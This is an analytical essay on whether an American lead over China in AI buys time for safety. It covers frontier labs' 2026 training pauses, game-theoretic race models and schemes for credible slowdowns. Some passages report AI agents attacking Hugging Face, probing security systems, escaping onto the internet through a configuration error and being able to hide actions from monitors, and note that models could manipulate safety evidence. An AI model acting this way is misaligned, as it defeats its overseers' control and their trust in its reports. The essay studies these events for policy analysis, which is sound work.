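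The lead sometimes passed between models from the same company. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks in the autumn, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Seven weeks is therefore how long a model stayed on top, and a company could stay there longer by releasing another. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, including some increases too small to be statistically meaningful.

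The scores are a better measure of how much room each company had. The last column below divides each gap by the trend of 14 points a year to estimate how long each company would need to catch up if OpenAI stopped and the others continued at that rate.

| Company | Best model on the index by June 2026 | Score | Time behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | About a week |
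| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 months |

That June, OpenAI was about a week ahead of Anthropic and seven months ahead of the closest Chinese developer. If OpenAI alone had stopped for six months, Anthropic would have passed it almost at once, and Google and Meta would have caught up near the end, but it would still have been slightly ahead of every Chinese developer. These figures are rough, because the plausible range for a single score spans about ten points and Epoch had no score for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. But the order explains why a lead over China gives a company so little freedom to stop.

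The United States would have lost nothing from OpenAI's stop, because Anthropic's models would have kept the country ahead. A company that slows down alone gives up its position in the American market. The national lead shrinks only if the other leading American companies slow down too, and no company can arrange that by itself. Chip controls don't protect a company that slows down from its American competitors. If they had doubled the gap to Alibaba from seven months to 14, the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic would still have been a week.

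This weakens the common claim that Chinese competition is what prevents American companies from being careful. It also weakens the advocates' hope that reducing that competition would make them careful. Something would have to restrain all the American companies at once, such as the law Dario Amodei has asked for.

A company can sometimes gain from being careful. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that rivals then become more interested in copying those practices. He calls this a race to the top, and claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but argues that a company could set the same example from second place, and that trying to be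 first encourages everyone else to hurry.

A good example works best for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a report on risks. Stopping a training run for six months would set a rival back much further, and a recruit's remark is unlikely to persuade a rival to do it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its training twice within three months, at a time when it had almost no lead over Anthropic.

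OpenAI's first stop was partly a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet, and it reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. The other reason was Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. On August 7 OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the level of cyber capability it calls Critical, at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously slowed one of its own models over such concerns.

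OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

OpenAI spent the two-week stop on safety. It isolated its training environments more strictly from the internet, extended its monitoring and applied its alignment methods at more stages of training. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test of a situation it already knew about.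 The company also credits several long-running alignment projects, so the stop can explain only part of the improvement.

Despite these repairs, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed several previously unknown flaws that they found. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

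Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for released models, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Was a lead over China a stated reason? |
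|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | No |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access in September | 11 days | Not in press reports |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | A decision to improve alignment and security | At least six weeks, to January | Only indirectly |

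OpenAI mentioned neither China nor a lead in its statements of August 18 and September 1. It gave the danger from its own models as the reason for the delays. Amodei discussed China in the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay. He wrote that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he made that point to defend his proposed law. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead.

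That year, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused some of its training environments. Anthropic's pause is closer to what advocates of buying time want, because it affected training and not just release.

Anthropic has also begun to automate some of its alignment research with its own models. If this works, safety research could speed up along with capabilities, and the company would need less of a lead to make its systems safe. But a model that can plan and run alignment experiments can usually help with other AI research too, so it may also shorten the time left to make systems safe. Anthropic also says in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they may be capable of manipulating the evidence, and that analysts should then treat much of it as possibly suspect.

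Sceptics in the United States read the companies' caution much as Chinese commentators do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also expects outside evaluators to fail unless the government requires them. He argues that evaluators who earned as much as Anthropic's staff would be paid by people invested in the company, while those who earned a fraction of that would eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside the banks.

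His remark about the share sale is a fair test of priorities, but the delayed training run did follow within weeks of it. Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out in time. OpenAI's pauses followed an attack on another company and an escape onto the internet, which were both hard to miss, but a model that concealed its faults would give no such signal.

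The pauses give little support to the argument that chip controls buy time. OpenAI's two general stops totaled 25 days, less than an eighth of a seven-month lead. Each pause, including Anthropic's, would have fit easily within the four-to-six-month lead the United States might have had without controls.

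## Whether seeking a lead produces caution or more racing

The pauses of 2026 show how two companies behaved when their rivals were weeks or months behind. No American developer has had a two-year lead over China, so we can't tell from the pauses how one would behave with that lead. Researchers have approached that question through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

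### How a lead buys safety in the simplest model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team.

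A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but each precaution lowers its score and tempts the second team to overtake it by being less careful. If the leader wins with a safety level of *s*, the second team's average payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its average payoff from winning would then be about *s* − Δ. It holds back if (1 − *e*) × *s* is at least *s* − Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

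With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 and cuts the chance to 20%.

A lead of 1 in these units is the advantage a team would gain by abandoning every precaution. To turn that into months, suppose that full precautions take 24 months longer than none, the upper end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted. With an enmity of 0.8, the formula gives these results:

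| Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.16 | 84% |
| 7 months | 0.36 | 64% |
| 12 months | 0.63 | 38% |
| 24 months | 1 | 0% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts, but they show why a lead appeals to safety advocates. Each extra month makes the leader about five percentage points safer, until it is completely safe after a little over 19 months. Chip controls may have added one to three months to the American lead, which would add roughly 5 to 16 points.

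The leader in this model also uses its lead to take precautions, as the buying-time argument requires. Until it reaches complete safety, it takes so many that it finishes only just ahead of the second team. This result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that every team knows the true risk and wants to avoid a disaster. A leader who thought the warnings exaggerated would take fewer precautions with the same lead. A real company also has reasons to hurry that the model omits, such as revenue, even when no rival is close enough to overtake it.

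The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is a discouraging precedent for the idea that a lead produces caution. American physicists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and they went ahead with the first test although some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

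In the formula, safety depends on the lead divided by enmity, so a policy that lengthens the lead may leave the leader no more careful if it also raises enmity. If controls lengthen the lead from five months to seven, they make the leader safer only if they raise enmity by less than 40%. An enmity of 0.6, for example, would have to stay below 0.84.

Enmity here means how bad a rival's success would be, so it depends partly on what the rival says it will do after winning. Transformer describes a strategy from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies in return for AI's economic benefits or face a superior, AI-equipped military. A Chinese leader who took this plan seriously would put enmity close to 1.

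### When a larger lead brings more danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that it can when the race takes place over time. In their model, two countries gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A country that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

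The result depends on how hostile the countries are and how capable the laggard is. The laggard waits if hostility is only moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If hostility is high and its inferior technology might still win, it gambles on that technology, because waiting probably means losing. If it caught up, it would become more careful, because it could hope to win without gambling. The leader may also rush, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

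With a hostile rival, then, the danger tends to be lowest when the rival is hopelessly far behind and highest when it is behind but still capable. Chip controls could put China in either position. The model would predict more recklessness if the controls moved Chinese developers from near parity to behind but still capable, and less if they pushed them out of contention. The model does not measure the gap in months, so it cannot show which case a gap of three to ten months resembles.

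The result may apply less to AI than to some weapons. A Chinese company that released a weak model early would not gain a decisive advantage over an American company with a better one. But it could still gamble by letting AI systems run its research with little supervision. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a reason to widen or narrow gaps between great powers. They think it may be more effective to reduce hostility, or to use rewards and penalties to discourage both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

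A government that believes it is falling behind can also act in ways that neither model includes. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

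Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, neither country deploys anything while the gap lasts, and if they draw level they deploy only a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster.

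This is a problem for advocates of buying time, because a few months of alignment research might produce this kind of partial progress. The problem disappears once the technology is safe enough that everyone would deploy it anyway. It is also smaller when rivals are very hostile, because they are already willing to deploy it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the Oxford model by adding luck. In their version, the country with better performance is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number they call decisiveness determines how much its advantage improves its odds. With a performance advantage of 0.2, a country wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 5 and 98% at 20. Skipping precautions hardly changes the odds when decisiveness is low, so both countries are careful, but when it is high, a small sacrifice of safety can decide the race.

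Races may become more decisive as the path to success gets clearer. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in open journals around 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists stopped publishing and the government spent heavily on the work.

AI that improves itself could raise decisiveness in the same way, because a small head start would grow. A lead of the same size would then produce less caution than it does today.

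A leader's caution also does less good if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster. Suppose the winner's precautions account for 70% of overall safety and the loser's for the other 30%. If the United States wins with a safety level of 0.9 while China chooses 0.3, overall safety is only 0.72. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both countries take fewer precautions when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a model can do damage during testing, before anyone has won the race.

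### Several companies in the leading country

These models treat each country as a single competitor or do not mention countries, so applying them to a country with several competing companies takes an extra step. The Oxford formula still shows the main difference, because it defines the lead as the gap between the first and second teams, whichever country the second team is in.

In June 2026 OpenAI was about a week ahead of Anthropic and seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. With the same invented inputs as before, a seven-month lead allows a safety level of 0.36, and a one-week lead allows about 0.01. American companies presumably mind each other's success less than the two governments mind each other's. But even if enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic were only 0.1, OpenAI's safety level would be about 0.1. Enmity between the two companies would have to fall below about 0.03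 before the Chinese developer became the rival that limited OpenAI's caution.

In this model, chip controls that doubled the gap with China would not make OpenAI more careful, because its safety level would still depend on its one-week lead over Anthropic. If a law held all the American companies to the same precautions, they would act more like one team, and the relevant lead would be the seven months they have over China. The controls would make American developers safer only after something had stopped those developers from racing one another.

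Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If enmity is 1 and the teams' capabilities vary about as much as precautions can affect their scores, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 88% with seven. Removing two Chinese companies from a field of seven would lower the chance of disaster by only about four percentage points.

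Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner will probably be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. In a three-player version of their model, Stafford and colleagues found that two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader, but only at intermediate levels of enmity and laggard capability. This arrangement resembles two American companies racing one Chinese company, except that the model does not include the possibility of the two leaders being subject to the same laws.

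### Whether arguing for controls fed the race

The models take enmity as given, but people can increase it by persuading others that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. Advocates of chip controls have made that case to Washington for years. Critics suspect that the advocates gave American companies an argument against safety rules.

Companies and their allies have used the argument. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though the warning may not have persuaded him. The following year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China.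 In its recommendations for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri documents this belief in both industry and government. OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

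Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to alignment. While ordering the armed forces to adopt AI widely, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). On this view, a longer lead might reduce the risk of moving slowly, but Hegseth did not name any lead at which the balance would change.

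Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. In 2023 Chinese regulators removed a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Some scholars read the change as an effort to help Chinese companies compete. The evidence is less direct than in the United States, because Chinese officials do not deliberate in public, but it suggests that each government can use the other's haste to justify its own.

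The argument has not always worked. Supporters of the proposed ban on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that America could not let China get the upper hand, but the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. California and New York then adopted safety laws. The argument has worked much better in the White House than in the Senate or the state capitals.

It is harder to show that advocates of chip controls caused any of this. Transformer traces the 2022 controls partly to officials who worried about very advanced AI, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at the Oxford institute that published the race model. Officials in the Biden administration increasingly believed that whoever built human-level AI first might gain lasting dominance. Trump's officials kept the idea of a race and used it to justify removing safeguards.

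Abiri also quotes Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In its recommendations for the Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but it also asked for federal capacity to test powerful models quickly. Its position was therefore more mixed than Abiri's summary of the industry suggests, though a legislator could easily forget the request for testing and remember only what the company said about China.

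Defenders of the controls can reply that companies would have cited competition with China anyway. Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg both did so at least four years before the first broad chip controls. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. According to Transformer, one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

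Several of those who now cite China as a reason not to regulate AI also oppose strict chip controls. A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tightening the controls, and David Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. Their opposition to safety rules evidently did not depend on the argument for chip controls.

This reply is convincing about where the race argument came from but less convincing about its force. A senator can dismiss a warning about China more easily when it comes from Meta, which wants fewer rules, than when it comes from a scientist known for worrying about AI safety. Advocates of the controls probably did not invent the race argument, but they may have made it more respectable, though nobody has measured how much difference this made.

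The rhetoric can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan appeared. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had complained that the plan's opening line on achieving global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But the complaint was about the language of dominance, and Washington could restrict chips without using it.

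Arbel and Tokson think the race is partly self-reinforcing. When one country invests heavily to protect itself, the other sees preparations for attack and invests more, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader that speeds up tends to speed up its rivals too. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret but proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

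That is a good reason not to seek a lead by hurrying, but a much weaker reason not to seek one by holding China back, as Amodei prefers. Releasing a model may teach Chinese developers how to train a better one, whereas withholding chips does not. The controls can still worsen the security dilemma, however, because Beijing sees them as hostile whatever Washington's reasons.

Arbel and Tokson leave open whether competition with China puts real pressure on American companies or gives them a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A longer lead should make the companies more careful if the pressure is real, but if China is only an excuse, they will find another and continue to neglect safety.

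### Making a promise to slow down believable

Chinese officials can read a new chip rule the day the United States publishes it, but they cannot see a president's private intention to slow down later. That intention also might not survive an election or a frightening Chinese breakthrough. Until the United States slows down, a government that plans to use its lead for safety looks the same to them as one that wants to dominate.

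With a long enough lead, the United States could in principle slow down even if Beijing did not believe it would. But if Beijing expects the Americans to race to the end, it has strong reason to keep its own developers going at full speed and to accept risks. A credible American promise to share the benefits after winning would also lower enmity, which makes both sides safer in the race models.

Four arrangements could make a slowdown more believable than a speech would:

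| Arrangement | What Beijing could check | How Washington could back out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits that ease when conditions are met | Whether the chips arrive | By changing the conditions or halting deliveries |
| Outside inspection | What inspectors report | By restricting their access |
| Binding American law | The text, the penalties and any repeal | By repealing the law or declining to enforce it |
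| Verified agreement | American data centres | By withdrawing or running a secret project |

**Conditional chip limits.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, and an international agency would certify that the country's rules met a common standard. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. The controls would then apply to any country with unsafe AI development, and China could end them for itself by becoming certified. Belfield would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add random audits of chip locations.

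This would show more convincingly than any statement that the controls were about safety. But an import ban is a weak threat to the United States, whose own companies design the chips, so the conditions would constrain China more than the United States unless Washington accepted certification too. And when Trump relaxed the limits on the H200, he asked for a payment and set no safety condition, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that access to chips depended on money rather than safety.

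Washington might also hesitate because it cannot recall chips after delivery. As Silicon Ranch suggested, it could start with rented computing time, which a supplier can cut off. A bolder offer would be to relax the controls if American companies broke a promised slowdown, so that racing would shrink the US lead. However, a government prepared to break its promise of a slowdown could also break its promise to relax the controls.

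The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI provide some outside inspection, but they work under arrangements the companies agreed to and publish only part of what they find. A sceptical foreign government would want evidence that doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 technical ways to get such evidence and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

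Some crude methods of detecting AI training already exist. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not tested it systematically against customers trying to disguise their work. Power meters can show that a data centre is busy, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. A company that paused training and used the same chips to serve customers might look almost unchanged.

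A meter built into the chip would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies began in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away.

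Inspection may also reveal how close the race is, and theoretical studies differ on whether that makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, secrecy becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, at which a team with a performance advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Beyond that point, rivals who learn that they are evenly matched drop their precautions to win.

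Their account of the missile race shows how secrecy can drive an arms buildup. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Reliable information might have prevented much of this buildup by showing Washington that it was not behind.

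Inspectors could avoid some of the danger by checking how AI companies use their chips without publishing how capable the companies' unreleased models are. Public test scores already give both countries a fair idea of who is ahead, so secrecy protects less than it would in a weapons programme.

A binding law like the one Amodei proposed in November would cover every American developer, which no company's promise can do. Beijing could read it and watch whether regulators enforced it. Congress would have to vote publicly to repeal it, so China would get some warning.

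Within four months of returning to office, Trump had abandoned both Biden's AI order and Biden's rule on worldwide chip licences. Neither was an act of Congress, which would be harder to remove. But Amodei wants democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allows, and a statute written on that principle would permit American companies to speed up whenever China came close. Beijing could believe a promise to slow down on those terms and still gain little from it, since it would guarantee that China stayed behind.

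A verified treaty could bind both countries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it than by racing. But when the rewards for being ahead are very large, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

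Anthropic's claim that a large lead gives Washington leverage is only partly right, because a lead can be too large for a bargain as well as too small. The bargain also requires the leader to share knowledge, while American companies and officials currently try to stop knowledge from leaking to China. They could share safety methods and protect the rest, but only if those methods were valuable enough to Beijing and did not also help it build more capable models.

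A treaty faces the same technical obstacles as inspection, with more at stake if a country cheats. An agreement reached in the next few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, chip registries, power records and remote thermal images. These could help find a large undeclared data centre but would be much less reliable at showing what a declared one was training.
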